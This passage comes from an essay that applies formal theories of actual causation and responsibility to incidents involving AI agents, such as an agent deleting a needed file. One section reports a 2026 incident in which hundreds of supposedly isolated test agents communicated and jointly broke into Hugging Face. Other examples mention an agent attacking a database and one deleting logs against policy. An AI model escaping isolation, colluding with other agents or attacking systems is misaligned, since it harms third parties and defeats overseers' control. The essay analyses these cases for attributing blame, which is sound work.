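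The measure also depends on which settings are permitted. In the file incident, the agent's degree is 1 if we may hold R at 0, its actual value, because that requires no change. If we rule out that setting because working scripts don't crash, we have to take the script off the schedule instead. That is one change, so the degree falls to 1/2. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) makes the same point about Suzy's rock.

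Chockler and Halpern distinguish responsibility from blame, which depends on what an agent knew or should have known. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. The marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10, because that is the degree of responsibility he could have expected to bear. Neither measure accounts for intentions, so they don't settle who was morally at fault.

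### Which variables are an agent's decisions

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a test that separates decisions from other events. It defines an agent as a system that would change how it chooses its actions if those actions had different effects. A rock that happens to fit a pipe can cause a blockage, but it is not an agent under this definition because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

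In their main example, a mouse on ice chooses to go left or right. It ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Each variable (the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese) is paired with a second variable, called its mechanism, which describes how the first depends on the others. The experimenter changes one mechanism at a time, lets the mouse learn about the change, and checks whether the mouse's decision rule changes.

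If the cheese is moved mostly to the left, the mouse starts going left. Two further checks then sort the variables:

- The mouse's choice is a decision if it stops responding to such changes once the choice no longer affects anything.
- Getting the cheese is an objective if the mouse still responds to changes in where the cheese is after everything that depends on getting it has been cut off. Position fails this check, because the mouse stops caring how slippery the ice is once position has no bearing on the cheese.

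Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure finds the right decisions and objectives under five assumptions. One is that agents respond optimally to every change, which real AI agents often won't do.

By this definition, most policies trained by reinforcement learning are not agents, because they don't adapt after training. The policy together with its training process is an agent, since training in a changed environment would have produced a different policy. A system built on a language model may qualify on its own. If it stops using a delete command after reading that the command no longer frees any space, it has adapted without retraining. Training could also move the boundary that a system draws between its own acts and other events.

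The test's results depend on which variables the model includes. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a thermometer, with variables for its blueprint, the finished instrument and whether its readings are correct. When the model includes all three, the test labels the blueprint as the decision and correct readings as the objective. Leaving out only the blueprint makes the instrument the decision, and leaving out only the readings makes it the objective. Similarly, if a model leaves out an operator's choice of instructions, the test may label the agent's action as the decision, even if the agent only carried out that choice.

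The number of agents can also change. In an actor-critic system, one component predicts rewards and another uses those predictions to choose actions. The test finds two agents in a detailed model and one in a coarser model, and Kenton and colleagues accept both descriptions. But they count it as an error that the test merges a human and a robot that share an objective into a single agent. It would also merge ten copies with one objective, so we can't use it to decide whether to give them ten variables or one.

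### Agents that respond to one another

When agents react to what others do, holding one agent's action fixed while changing another's can give odd results. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) studies this in a standard model in which several agents act over time and each sees only part of the situation. The paper adds a variable for each agent's information state, which is whatever the agent bases its choice on at that moment.

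In an example from Triantafyllou and colleagues, a bodyguard puts an antidote in the victim's water. An assassin sees this and poisons the wine, and the victim dies. Under the modified version, the bodyguard's choice is a cause of the death, because the victim would live if the antidote were in the wine and the poison stayed there too. But if the bodyguard had put the antidote in the wine, the assassin would have poisoned the water. The bodyguard had no control over the outcome, so Triantafyllou and colleagues think it is wrong to call that choice a cause. The same problem would arise for a security team that can protect only one of two servers from an agent that sees which one the team chose.

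Their own definition starts from a smallest set of actions that, if changed, would have prevented the outcome. An action in this set is part of the cause if its agent would have had the same information when choosing it, and only a background condition if the information would have been different. The bodyguard's action is not in the set, because changing the assassin's action is enough. For the agent that checks the folder twice, the deletion at 09:00 is the cause. The agent's inaction at 09:03 is a background condition, because it would have found the file there if it had not already deleted it.

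That case also exposes a problem with degrees of responsibility. Triantafyllou and colleagues use a form of the Chockler–Halpern measure for the modified version. In this form, variables held at their actual values also count and lower the degree. An agent that would have tried again therefore has a degree of 1/2, while one that would have tried only once has a degree of 1. Being willing to try again should not halve an agent's responsibility. The alternative measures that Triantafyllou and colleagues propose leave an agent's own background actions out of the count, so both agents get 1.

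Triantafyllou and colleagues compared the definitions in simulated card games between two teams of two. With six cards each, the two players under study took 12 actions per game. In at least half of these games, the modified version treated two or more actions as parts of causes when the new definition would treat them as background. Correcting such differences changed the players' degrees of responsibility, and the largest total change in any game was 50 to 112 percent, depending on the measure. "Correcting" here means bringing the results into line with principles that the researchers themselves proposed, but the choice of definition can still matter a great deal. Their exhaustive search for causes would be slow in larger cases, so *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (2023) replaces it with a tree search.

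In later work from the same group, *Agent-Specific Effects* (2023), Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues measure how much of an action's effect passes through other agents. They simulate an AI system that recommends treatments for sepsis and a clinician who can override them. A different recommendation might have saved a patient only because the clinician would have reacted to it differently. To isolate the effect that passes through the clinician, they keep the AI's actual actions and have the clinician act as if the AI had recommended something else. They find that an action's effect is often largely due to how other agents behave.

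In *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) divide the whole effect of an action into parts. In one simulated case, the treatment failed but would have had an 82 percent chance of success if the clinician had overridden the AI at step 10. About 46 percent of this effect came from how the AI and the clinician would have acted afterwards, and 54 percent from the change in the patient's condition. They suggest that the clinician should get 73.5 percent of the blame if the clinician could not have been expected to foresee the AI's responses.

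Effects measured separately for each agent didn't add up to the joint effect, and the gaps were as large as 95 percent. The group therefore uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages what each agent adds to every possible combination of the others.

In one experiment, a language model directed two robots in a simulated delivery task, and the researchers made one robot pick up a different object. The model responded with new instructions, but the method assigned it no share of the effect. This was because only the robots could act on the environment, and the method held their actions fixed when it tested the model's contribution. The instructions could still have a large effect if we varied them directly, so an agent that works through helpers needs a variable for its instructions and a test that lets the helpers respond.

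All these figures also depend on assumptions about chance, because different causal models can fit the same observed behaviour but give different results for what would have happened otherwise. Triantafyllou and colleagues acknowledge that such assumptions often fail in practice.

Some harms arise only from a combination of agents. Rustagi and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*, consider warehouse robots that do no harm separately but block a corridor when several carry large shelves through it. They divide a joint penalty according to how much each robot could have reduced the harm, and vary only features relevant to that harm, such as the size of the robot's load. Their formula adds a constant to each robot's score, so even a robot that could not have reduced the harm can get some blame. If that robot was not a cause, its degree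 of responsibility under Chockler and Halpern's definition would be 0.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the evaluation organisation METR, reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reports that the agents pursued goals they could not have achieved individually.

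If the 700 were interchangeable and m of them would have been enough, each has a degree of responsibility of 1/(701 − m). That is 1/699 if m is 2, 1/351 if m is 350, and 1 if all 700 were needed. We can therefore learn almost nothing about how much any one of them mattered from the number of participants. Agents that divide up work are also unlikely to be interchangeable, and one whose contribution the rest relied on could be a but-for cause.

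A single variable for the group can be used without knowing m, but someone has to decide who belongs to the group. About 500 agents communicated but did not join the attack. If one of their messages helped the others, it could be a cause, but only a model with variables for messages can show this. OpenAI's decision to run the test is another possible cause, and it is a but-for cause if the break-in would not have happened without it.

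One model can include all these variables, so an investigator doesn't have to choose between blaming the company, the group and the individual agents. But the figures for individual agents may then depend on which version is used. If the agents shared a policy and the model has a variable for it, the original version could again give each of 700 interchangeable participants a degree of 1/2, however few were needed. The updated and modified versions would still give 1/(701 − m).

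## Checking that a causal model fits the situation

An investigator may also have to check a causal model built by someone else, such as the company whose agent deleted the files. Philosophers call this the question of which models are apt. McDonald points out that variables and equations can't be apt on their own, because they don't describe anything real until someone says what each variable stands for. Aptness also depends on the situation and on the model's purpose, which here is to find out what caused what.

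How strict the conditions must be depends on how we combine the results of several apt models. As McDonald explains, many accounts count c as a cause of e if it is a cause in at least one apt model, while others require it to be a cause in every apt model. An "at least one" account has to exclude models that add false causes, such as the file model without R, where the original and updated versions count the script's place on the schedule as a cause. An "every" account has to exclude models that miss real causes, such as the one with only A and D.

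### Four agreed conditions

Everyone in this literature accepts four conditions, according to McDonald. The examples in the table are about AI agents.

| Condition | What it requires | A model that passes | A model that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The exogenous variables have their true values, and the equations hold | The four-variable file model | The same model, if the script had lost its permission to delete files |
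| Exclusivity | No two values of one variable can hold at once | One variable: the agent deletes the file, or it doesn't | One variable: the agent deletes the file, or it sends an email |
| Exhaustivity | One of the variable's values must hold | The user approves, refuses or doesn't answer | The user approves or refuses |
| Distinctness | Any value of one variable can hold together with any value of another | "The agent deletes this file" and "the script is on the schedule" | "The agent deletes this file" and "the agent deletes at least one file" |

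In the accuracy example, if the script lacks permission, the equation for R is false. The file would then have survived if the agent had left it alone, so the deletion would be a but-for cause after all.

Requiring variables to be distinct keeps us from mistaking logical connections for causal ones. An agent that deletes a particular file has necessarily deleted at least one file, but the first fact doesn't cause the second.

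Models of the same situation can all be accurate and still imply different causes. The model with only A and D is accurate, because the file would have been gone at 10:00 whatever the agent did. The model with A, S and D is also accurate. All three file models meet the accuracy requirement, so choosing between them requires another criterion.

### What could have been different

Three of the four conditions depend on what is possible. McDonald asks whether a variable for the colour of a bell pepper needs a value for every visible colour or only for the colours peppers can have.

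In the railway switch example, flipping the switch was a cause of the train's arrival when each track had its own variable, but not when one variable covered both. McDonald observes that the model with two track variables is apt only if "a train is on the left-hand track" and "a train is on the right-hand track" are distinct possibilities. If there could only have been one train, the tracks could not both have been occupied at once, so the two possibilities belong in one variable and the flip is not a cause. If there could have been a second train, the possibilities are distinct and the flip is a cause.

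A second train is logically possible, yet most people would say that the flip didn't cause the arrival, so logical possibility seems too loose a standard. McDonald suggests judging the conditions relative to a "modal profile", an account of how the situation could have varied while remaining, in some important sense, the same situation. She leaves open whether any profile is the correct one. It is also odd for the verdict to depend on a second train, since the argument that the flip is a cause relies on a case with empty tracks rather than two full ones.

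The same question comes up when an agent sends a job to one of two servers, either of which would have finished it. Whether "server 1 runs the job" and "server 2 runs the job" are distinct depends on whether the system could have run the job twice. Here an engineer may be able to check this in the configuration.

### Three disputed conditions

**Independent manipulability** requires every combination of values to be possible across all the variables. McDonald thinks this appears to follow from distinctness if both use the same standard of possibility. However, she states distinctness for two variables at a time, and three variables can meet that condition in pairs even when some combination of all three values is impossible. Suppose two agents each approve or reject a change, and a third variable represents whether they agree. Any two of these values can occur together, but the agents can't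 disagree if both approve. The model passes if the third variable instead represents a message reporting that they agree, because the message can be wrong.

The four-variable file model passes only if we allow unusual events. A and R could both be 1 only if somebody restored the file between 09:00 and 09:05, so that the script could delete it again. A and R are therefore much like the two tracks.

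**Serious possibilities** is the requirement that a model represent only possibilities worth taking seriously. It mainly serves to rule out absurd causes, such as Putin's failure to water the plant in Halpern and Pearl's example. Under this requirement, a model of the lost file can include the administrator's failure to restore it, but not a passing hacker's failure to break in and restore it. McDonald notes that if people decide which possibilities are serious, then what caused what depends partly on them, unless someone can find a standard that doesn't depend on us.

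**Stability** requires that a verdict not change just because someone adds or removes a variable. The model with A, S and D fails, since adding R changes whether the script's place on the schedule counts as a cause. The four-variable model does better. If we add a variable for whether the agent's command reaches the file system, the agent's deletion is still a cause and the schedule still isn't. Few philosophers defend stability as a separate condition, according to McDonald. Most want it to follow from another requirement that explains which variables a model needs.

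### Different causes from the same equations

One causal model can be accurate for two situations even though we judge their causes differently. Accuracy can't solve this problem, which Hall and Hitchcock each pointed out in 2007 and which McDonald, in *Essential Structure for Causal Models*, calls the problem of structural isomorphs.

Take the file incident again, with the script's place on the schedule as an exogenous fact:

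R = not A

D = A or R

Now suppose a boulder falls towards a hiker, who sees it coming, jumps aside and survives. Let F be 1 if the boulder falls, C be 1 if the spot where the hiker was standing stays clear, and H be 1 if the hiker survives:

C = not F

H = F or C

The equation for H holds because a falling boulder makes the hiker jump, and a hiker whose spot stays clear has no need to. The equations have the same form as those for the file, and the values match too:

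| | File incident | Hiker |
|---|---|---|
| Supposed cause | A = 1: the agent deletes the file | F = 1: the boulder falls |
| Fact to hold fixed | R = 0: the script doesn't delete it | C = 0: the spot doesn't stay clear |
| Outcome | D = 1: the file is gone | H = 1: the hiker survives |

Any definition based only on equations and values must treat the two cases alike. If we hold R at 0 and remove the deletion, the file survives. If we hold C at 0 and remove the fall, a boulder lands on the spot without warning and the hiker dies. So the agent's deletion caused the file to be missing, and by the same reasoning the boulder's fall caused the hiker to survive. The first result seems right, but the second seems wrong because the fall was the only threat to the hiker.

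A second pair of examples consists of the bodyguard who puts an antidote in unpoisoned coffee and the forest fire with lightning and a match. Let U be 1 if the coffee is unpoisoned, K be 1 if the bodyguard adds the antidote, and V be 1 if the drinker survives. Then V = U or K, which has the same form as the equation for the fire, so the original and updated versions of the definition count both the antidote and the match as causes. The cases differ, though, because the match did burn while the antidote had no poison to neutralise.

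Hall's general point was that protection causes a good outcome only when it stops a threat. A neighbourhood patrol causes a family to sleep peacefully if it stops a burglary, but not if there are no burglars that night. Similarly, a filter that blocks dangerous commands from an AI agent is a safeguard on a day when the agent sends none, but it is not a cause of the server's survival. A company that wants to credit its filter with a year of safe operation has to show that the filter blocked at least one dangerous command.

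### Adding defaults to the model

Hall, Hitchcock, Halpern and others respond by adding information about which states are normal or a system's default. They give less weight, or none, to counterfactuals that depart from what is normal. The next section gives a formal version. The antidote matters only if we imagine poison in the coffee. Halpern notes that poisoned coffee is less normal than what happened, so imagining it can't show that the antidote was a cause. This approach also handles the hiker example, because it is abnormal for a boulder to land on a spot without having fallen towards it.

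The file incident is a harder test. Under the modified version, we can show that the agent's deletion was a cause only by imagining that the scheduled script finds the file and fails to delete it, which is abnormal for a working script. We get the right verdict only if this failure is at least as normal as what happened, which was an agent deleting a file that somebody needed. The original and updated versions avoid this problem because they let us imagine an ordinary morning with no script scheduled.

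McDonald objects more generally that there are many kinds of norm. Halpern and Hitchcock themselves mention moral obligations, social conventions, statistics and what is typical of a kind. A full account would have to say which of these count and what to do when they conflict. For example, an agent that deletes old logs every night against company policy is behaving normally by statistical standards but abnormally by the company's rules. McDonald also worries that this approach makes causation depend on human conventions, even on rules about who may take pens from a department's office.

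Halpern asks whether we would feel differently about the antidote in a world where poisoning was common. If poisoning were normal enough, his rule would make the antidote a cause of survival even on mornings when nobody had poisoned the coffee. That seems wrong, because the antidote does nothing on those mornings.

### Adding the missing variable

Thomas Blanchard and Jonathan Schaffer reject defaults in *Cause Without Default* (2017). As McDonald reports, they argue that the three-variable model of the coffee is inapt because it leaves out whether the antidote neutralises any poison. With a variable N for this, the equations become:

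N = K and not U

V = U or N

These equations are the same as those of the four-variable file model, with U replacing A, K replacing S and N replacing R. So the antidote is not a cause, for the same reason that the script's place on the schedule isn't, and we can conclude this without deciding whether poisoning is normal.

Blanchard and Schaffer require a model to include enough events to capture the "essential structure" of the situation. They concede that this is vague, and an investigator could use it to reject any model with an unwelcome verdict. McDonald therefore proposes a more exact condition, which she calls Evident Mediation. It concerns variables that come between two others:

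- A variable **fully mediates** between X and Z if it depends on X, Z depends on it, and it replaces X in the equation for Z. If Suzy is the only one throwing, "Suzy's rock hits the window" fully mediates between her throw and the window's shattering.
- A variable **partially mediates** if it depends on X and Z depends on it, but X stays in the equation for Z as well. N partially mediates between U and V, since both U and N appear in the equation for V.

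Evident Mediation allows a model to omit fully mediating variables. No model could include them all, because there are endlessly many events between a throw and a broken window. But the model must include every variable that would partially mediate between two variables it already has, as long as adding it keeps the model accurate. McDonald requires this because an outcome may depend on a cause only when we hold a third fact fixed, and that third fact may itself depend on the cause. She calls this de facto dependence. A definition can detect it only if the model has a variable for the third fact.

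In the file incident, R is such a variable because it depends on A, and D depends on both A and R. Evident Mediation therefore rules out the two smaller file models and requires a model that includes R, which gives the right verdict. Evident Mediation is also a better reason to add R than its usefulness in handling preemption.

McDonald argues that the principle doesn't require a variable for every possible obstacle that could keep a struck billiard ball from reaching the pocket. If there is no obstacle on the table, whether something blocks the ball doesn't depend on the strike, so a variable for blocking wouldn't be a mediator. But if the model already has a variable for an obstacle, it also needs one for whether the obstacle blocks the ball. Similarly, a model with a variable for whether an agent's filter is switched on needs another for whether the filter blocks a command.

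### The hiker again

Evident Mediation doesn't solve the hiker's case. McDonald discusses another case with the same equations, in which a bodyguard accidentally spills antidote into a king's coffee. An assassin who has to poison the coffee but doesn't want to kill the king sees this and adds the poison. The antidote removes a threat that exists only because of the antidote. The spill is still a cause of the king's survival even when a variable for neutralisation is added.

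Blanchard and Schaffer suggest that the remaining fault may be in the definition of causation, not in the model. McDonald instead considers accepting that the bodyguard's act is a cause. The bodyguard did add enough antidote to neutralise the poison, and we may resist calling this a cause because we don't want to give the bodyguard credit. She concedes that anyone who finds this explanation unsatisfying has a reason to prefer defaults. If an AI agent attacks a database and staff respond to the alarm by locking it down, the case has the same structure as the boulder case. If the attack counts as a cause of the data's safety, we need some other reason to deny the agent credit for it.

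The hiker also raises a problem for McDonald's claim that omitting fully mediating variables does no harm. Let J be 1 if the hiker jumps, and leave out C:

J = F

H = J or not F

The fall is not a cause of survival in this model, because the hiker is safe whenever there is no fall, whatever the value of J. Now suppose we add C, with C = not F and H = J or C. C replaces F in the equation for H, so it fully mediates and we were free to omit it. But the fall is a cause in the larger model, because if we hold C at 0 and take away the fall, the hiker stays put and dies. McDonald suspects that accuracy and Evident Mediation are enough, and expects them to make a separate stability condition unnecessary. This example counts against that, at least for anyone who judges causes within a single model. On an "at least one" account, the overall verdict is stable, but that verdict is that the fall caused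 the hiker to survive.

### Halpern's reply

Halpern agrees that adding a variable for neutralisation is arguably the better way to deal with the antidote. But he gives several reasons for disagreeing with Blanchard and Schaffer's claim that we can therefore do without normality.

One example, from the philosopher Jonathan Livengood, is an election in an overwhelmingly Republican district. Jill, who usually votes Democrat, stays at home because the process disgusts her. Jack, who usually votes Republican, stays at home because his side will win anyway. Under the updated version, both abstentions are causes of the Republican victory, because if enough other people had voted Democrat, a Democratic vote from either Jack or Jill would have changed the result. But it would be very unusual for Jack to vote Democrat. If we take this into account, we can count only Jill's abstention as a cause, or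 count it as a much better cause than Jack's.

Halpern adds that people seem to consider what is normal when they judge causes, and that nobody has proved that extra variables can always replace normality. He did prove a similar result about the original and updated versions. Whenever the original version counts a single event as a cause and the updated version doesn't, adding variables can change the original version's result to match.

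His case is strongest as an account of how people talk about and rank causes. For someone investigating an AI agent, it seems better to look for a missing variable first, because logs and experiments can show whether a filter blocked a command but not which norm ought to count.

### What an outsider can test

Many of the tests are practical for an outside investigator who has the logs of an incident and a sandbox, which is an isolated copy of the system for experiments. However, some of the tests can only show that a model is wrong.

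To check the model's accuracy, the investigator may be able to get the values of the exogenous variables from the logs. To check the equation for R, the investigator can restore the file in the sandbox, keep the agent from running and see whether the script deletes the file. Equations for the agent's choices are harder to check and may need many runs, because an agent built on a language model may act differently each time.

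The values of a variable should be exclusive, meaning no two can hold together, and exhaustive, meaning they cover every possible case. A single record that violates either condition is enough to reject the variable. Finding no such record proves little, since the logs cover only what happened, not everything that could have.

To check that the variables are distinct and can be manipulated independently, the investigator can try to produce combinations of their values in the sandbox. Producing a combination shows that it is possible, but failing to produce one doesn't show that it is impossible, because the investigator may not have found the way. Ten yes-or-no variables have 1,024 combinations, so it makes sense to start with those that the verdict relies on.

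**Evident Mediation.** Once someone proposes a variable N between X and Z, three experiments can test it:

1. Change X and see whether N changes.
2. Hold X fixed, change N and see whether Z changes.
3. Hold N fixed, change X and see whether Z still changes.

If the answer is yes each time, N partially mediates and the model needs it. A "no" is less certain, because an effect may show up only when the other variables take unusual values. No experiment can rule out another such variable that nobody has thought of. McDonald suggests looking for obvious omissions and checking whether the model's results match our intuitions about the case. She admits that this isn't ideal. If we use intuition to decide whether a model is complete, we are less able to use the model to correct intuition, though someone who rejects the model's result should at least have to name the missing variable.

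Deciding which possibilities are serious and what counts as a default requires a judgement about what matters. Data can show how often agents delete files without asking, and a policy can show whether they were allowed to, but the investigator still has to decide which of the two to use. Deciding what could have varied is also partly a matter of judgement. A company may say that its agent could never have asked for confirmation because it had no tool for doing so. An investigator can verify that the tool was missing, but still has to decide whether to treat its absence as a fixed fact or as something the company could have changed.

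## Testing a verdict by adding variables

One way to check a verdict is to add a variable and see whether the verdict changes, as it did when R was added to the file model. Halpern and Hitchcock imagine a series of ever larger models of the same event. If the answer to "was this a cause?" kept switching, a lawyer could fairly object to an opponent who relied on, say, the seventh model. If every model after some point gave the same answer, Halpern and Hitchcock would take that as a strong reason to accept the model at that point. This test needs a rule about which variables can be added, and it works only if the answers eventually stop changing.

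### Additions that leave the old model intact

Without such a rule, anyone could get any verdict by adding variables. In the story of the two rocks, Halpern adds a variable that copies Billy's throw and makes the bottle shatter whenever it equals 1. Billy's throw is then a cause, but only because the new model includes a second way for it to break the bottle.

A conservative extension rules this out. Let M be a model and 𝒱 its set of endogenous variables. M′ is a conservative extension of M if two conditions hold:

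- M′ has the same exogenous variables as M, and its endogenous variables include all of 𝒱.
- For every context u, every variable X in 𝒱 and every setting w of the other variables W in 𝒱, (M, u) ⊨ [W ← w] X = x if and only if (M′, u) ⊨ [W ← w] X = x.

In other words, whatever values we give the other old variables, X comes out the same in both models. Halpern proves that the two models then agree on every statement about the old variables, including statements about interventions on only some of them. He compares using the larger model to looking at the same scene through a better magnifying glass.

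Billy's extra variable fails the test because, if Billy throws but we keep both rocks from hitting, the bottle stays intact in the old model and shatters in the new one. The larger file models pass. Let the exogenous variable u_S be 1 if the script is on the schedule. In the smallest model, D = A or u_S. The four-variable model has S = u_S, R = S and not A, and D = A or R. Both models give the same D for any values of A and u_S. Adding S and R is therefore conservative, but it changes the agent's deletion from a non-cause to a cause.

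### A verdict that never settles

Halpern shows in Theorem 6.1 that conservative additions can switch a verdict back and forth infinitely often. The proof uses the bodyguard with the antidote and a growing list of assassins. The version below uses only short equations.

Let A be 1 if the bodyguard puts antidote in the coffee and B be 1 if the drinker survives. Nobody has poisoned the coffee, so in the starting model B is 1 whatever A is, and A = 1 is therefore not a cause of B = 1.

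**Adding X1.** Let X1 be 1 if a first assassin leaves the coffee alone, as in fact happens. The new equation is

B = A or X1

Unless somebody intervenes on X1, it is 1 and B is 1 whatever A is, so the extension is conservative. If X1 is set to 0, the drinker survives when A is 1 and dies when A is 0, which satisfies AC2(a). AC2(b) also holds, because when A is 1 the drinker survives whether X1 is 0 or 1. A = 1 is therefore a cause under the original and updated versions.

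**Adding Y1.** Let Y1 be 1 if the antidote neutralises the first assassin's poison:

Y1 = A and not X1

B = X1 or Y1

Adding Y1, the variable that Blanchard and Schaffer wanted to add, is also a conservative extension, because substituting for Y1 gives "A or X1" again. But with Y1 in the model, A = 1 is no longer a cause. The drinker can die only if X1 is 0, and A has no effect on X1, so we have to set X1 to 0 ourselves. If we also fix the value of Y1, A makes no difference to B. If we don't, AC2(b) lets us return Y1 to its actual value, 0, and then the drinker dies even though A is 1.

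Adding a second assassin makes the antidote count as a cause again, and adding a variable for whether the second poison is neutralised reverses that verdict. The verdict can keep changing in this way indefinitely as more assassins and variables are added.

| Variable added | Equation for B | Original and updated versions | Modified version |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | B = 1 | A is not a cause | A is not a cause |
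| X1 | A or X1 | A is a cause | A and X1 together are a cause |
| Y1 | X1 or Y1 | A is not a cause | A is not even part of a cause |
| X2 | (X1 or Y1) and (X2 or A) | A is a cause | A and X2 together are a cause |
| Y2 | (X1 or Y1) and (X2 or Y2) | A is not a cause | A is not even part of a cause |

Under the modified version, A = 1 is at most part of a cause. In the model with X1, for example, A = 1 and X1 = 1 are a cause together. Halpern thinks that people often mean such parts when they talk about causes in everyday speech. Adding Y1 makes X1 = 1 a cause by itself, since we can now change X1 while holding Y1 at 0. The pair is then no longer minimal, so A = 1 is no longer part of a cause. As we add more variables, A = 1 can therefore also alternate without end between being part of a cause and not being part of one.

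Under the modified version, a single event that is a whole cause remains one in any conservative extension. Suppose A = 1 is such a cause in M. Then changing A prevents the outcome when certain other variables are held at their actual values. Those variables have the same actual values in the extension, and the same intervention has the same result, so A = 1 still passes the test. It also meets the minimality condition, because a single variable has no smaller part. Conservative additions can, however, turn a single event from a non-cause into a cause.

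The agent's deletion is a cause in the four-variable file model, so it remains one in every conservative extension of that model. Similarly, once the hiker model includes a variable for whether the hiker's spot stays clear, no conservative extension can remove the verdict that the boulder caused the hiker to survive, however wrong it seems.

### Ranking worlds by how normal they are

Halpern doesn't think endless switching is a problem in practice. A child may at first believe that throwing a rock is enough to break a bottle, and later learn that the rock has to hit it. But few further discoveries like this are likely to matter, except in very abnormal circumstances, because we would probably have noticed them sooner. The second assassin is an example of such circumstances. X2 made the antidote a cause only because we imagined that somebody had poisoned the coffee.

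He makes this precise with a normality ordering. A world is an assignment of values to all the endogenous variables, and s ⪰ s′ means that world s is at least as normal as world s′. Every world is at least as normal as itself, and if s ⪰ s′ and s′ ⪰ s″, then s ⪰ s″. The ordering may leave some pairs of worlds unranked.

Recall that AC2(a) looks for a setting in which the outcome fails to occur. The world that results from this setting is the witness world. If s_u is the actual world, the stricter condition is:

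- AC2(a+): AC2(a) holds with a witness world s for which s ⪰ s_u.

An analyst may therefore undo something unusual about what happened, but may not replace something normal with something less normal. An analyst can also use the ordering more mildly, keeping all the causes and grading each one by its most normal witness world.

Halpern and Hitchcock illustrate the strict rule with a hospital that has 100 doctors. One doctor is responsible for Billy but forgets to treat him, and he stays ill. They use numbers for the ranking, with higher numbers for less normal worlds:

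| World | Rank |
|---|---|
| No doctor is responsible for Billy and none treats him | 0 |
| One doctor is responsible and treats him | 1 |
| One doctor is responsible and nobody treats him (what happened) | 2 |
| One doctor is responsible and a different one treats him | 3 |

We may imagine the responsible doctor treating Billy, because that world is more normal than the actual one, but we may not imagine any of the other 99 doctors treating him. So only the responsible doctor's omission is a cause of his illness. A similar ranking of worlds by normality would single out the employee on call from the hundred who could have restored the deleted file.

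Whether the antidote counts as a cause depends on how the worlds are ranked. For the coffee, Halpern and Hitchcock give rank 0 to worlds with neither poison nor antidote, rank 1 to worlds with one of them and rank 2 to worlds with both. They conclude that the antidote is not a cause. But the actual world, with antidote and no poison, and the witness world, with poison and no antidote, both have rank 1. The rule allows ties, so the antidote still counts as a cause. Excluding it requires a ranking on which adding poison is less normal than adding antidote.

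They also worry that normality gives the modeller too much freedom. Anyone can defeat any causal claim by ranking the actual world as more normal than every witness world.

### When "not a cause" is final

When a model includes normality, a conservative extension must meet one more condition, which Halpern calls CE. If we can reach a world from the context by setting old variables, that world must be at least as normal as the actual world in the new ordering exactly when it was in the old ordering.

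The result also needs an assumption about the added variables. In context u, a variable V departs from its equation in a world if its value differs from the one the equation gives in u, given the rest of that world. A model *respects the equation* for V in u if no world in which V departs from its equation is at least as normal as the actual world. For R in the file model, this would mean that a morning on which the script breaks its rule is never as normal as what happened.

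Halpern's Theorem 6.3 concerns the updated version with AC2(a+). It assumes three things:

- M′ is a conservative extension of M and satisfies CE.
- X = x, which may involve several variables, is not a cause of φ in M and context u.
- In u, M′ respects the equations for all the added variables.

Therefore, X = x is not a cause of φ in M′ either, unless some smaller part of X = x was already a cause in M.

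The proof considers the witness world for X = x when X = x was not a cause before the variables were added. If every added variable in that world had the value its equation gives, setting the old variables alone would have given the same result, and X = x would already have passed AC2(a+). So some added variable must have a value other than the one its equation gives, and this makes the world not normal enough to count.

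A single variable has no smaller part, so a single event that is not a cause in M is not a cause in M′ either (Corollary 6.4). For both single events and joint causes, the verdict can't go from "cause" to "not a cause" and back to "cause" across three models, each of which extends the one before under the same assumptions (Corollary 6.5).

Joint causes can still go from "not a cause" to "cause" and back. In one of Halpern's examples, two scanners, B and C, both record a vote A. A collecting device D is 1 if both scanners are 1, and the candidate wins if A, B or D is 1. The updated version counts B = 1 alone as a cause of the win, so B = 1 and C = 1 together are not a minimal cause. Suppose we replace B in the equation for the win with a new variable that is 1 only if B is 1 and A is 0. Then neither scanner alone is a cause, but the two together are. If we also replace D in the same way, the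 two together are no longer a cause.

### Why the assumption is strong

Halpern calls the assumption about equations "clearly quite a strong one". Most successful arguments about causes rely on worlds that depart from some equation. For example, to show that Suzy's throw was a cause under the updated version, we imagine that neither child throws, although the context makes both throw. Such a world still seems quite normal because the ordering ranks only the values of endogenous variables and ignores the context. Assuming that a model respects a variable's equation in some context means assuming that the variable normally behaves as it does in that context.

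He thinks this is often reasonable for variables that nobody mentioned, since they usually have their expected values. For the assassins, he suggests a variable with three values: an assassin is present and poisons the coffee, is present and leaves it alone, or is absent. The normal value is "absent". If no assassin is there, it makes sense to treat the other two values as abnormal, and the antidote then never becomes a cause.

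The file incident shows how the assumption can affect a bad starting model. Halpern did not apply the assumption to this incident, so each step of the application needs checking.

1. The starting model has only A and D. The script is on the schedule, so D is 1 whatever A is, and the agent's deletion is not a cause.
2. The larger model adds R. In this context, R = not A and D = A or R. The extension is conservative because "A or not A" is always 1.
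3. Without normality, A = 1 is now a cause under all three versions. The witness world has A = 0, R = 0 and D = 0, and no other world has D = 0 unless we set D directly.
4. When A is 0, the equation for R gives 1, so R departs from its equation in the witness world.
5. If the larger model respects the equation for R, the witness world is not normal enough, and A = 1 is not a cause after all.

Corollary 6.4 gives the same answer. The assumption preserves the smallest model's verdict, even though adding R should have corrected it. A company could defend its agent this way by starting with A and D, insisting that a working script always deletes the files it finds, and presenting the result as a verdict that survives scrutiny.

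But the assumption is doubtful here. In the witness world, neither program deletes the file, and the file is still there. Most mornings are like that, and it would be odd to rank them as less normal than a morning on which an agent deletes a file that somebody needs. The witness world looks abnormal only if we remember that the script was on the schedule, and this model treats the schedule as part of the context.

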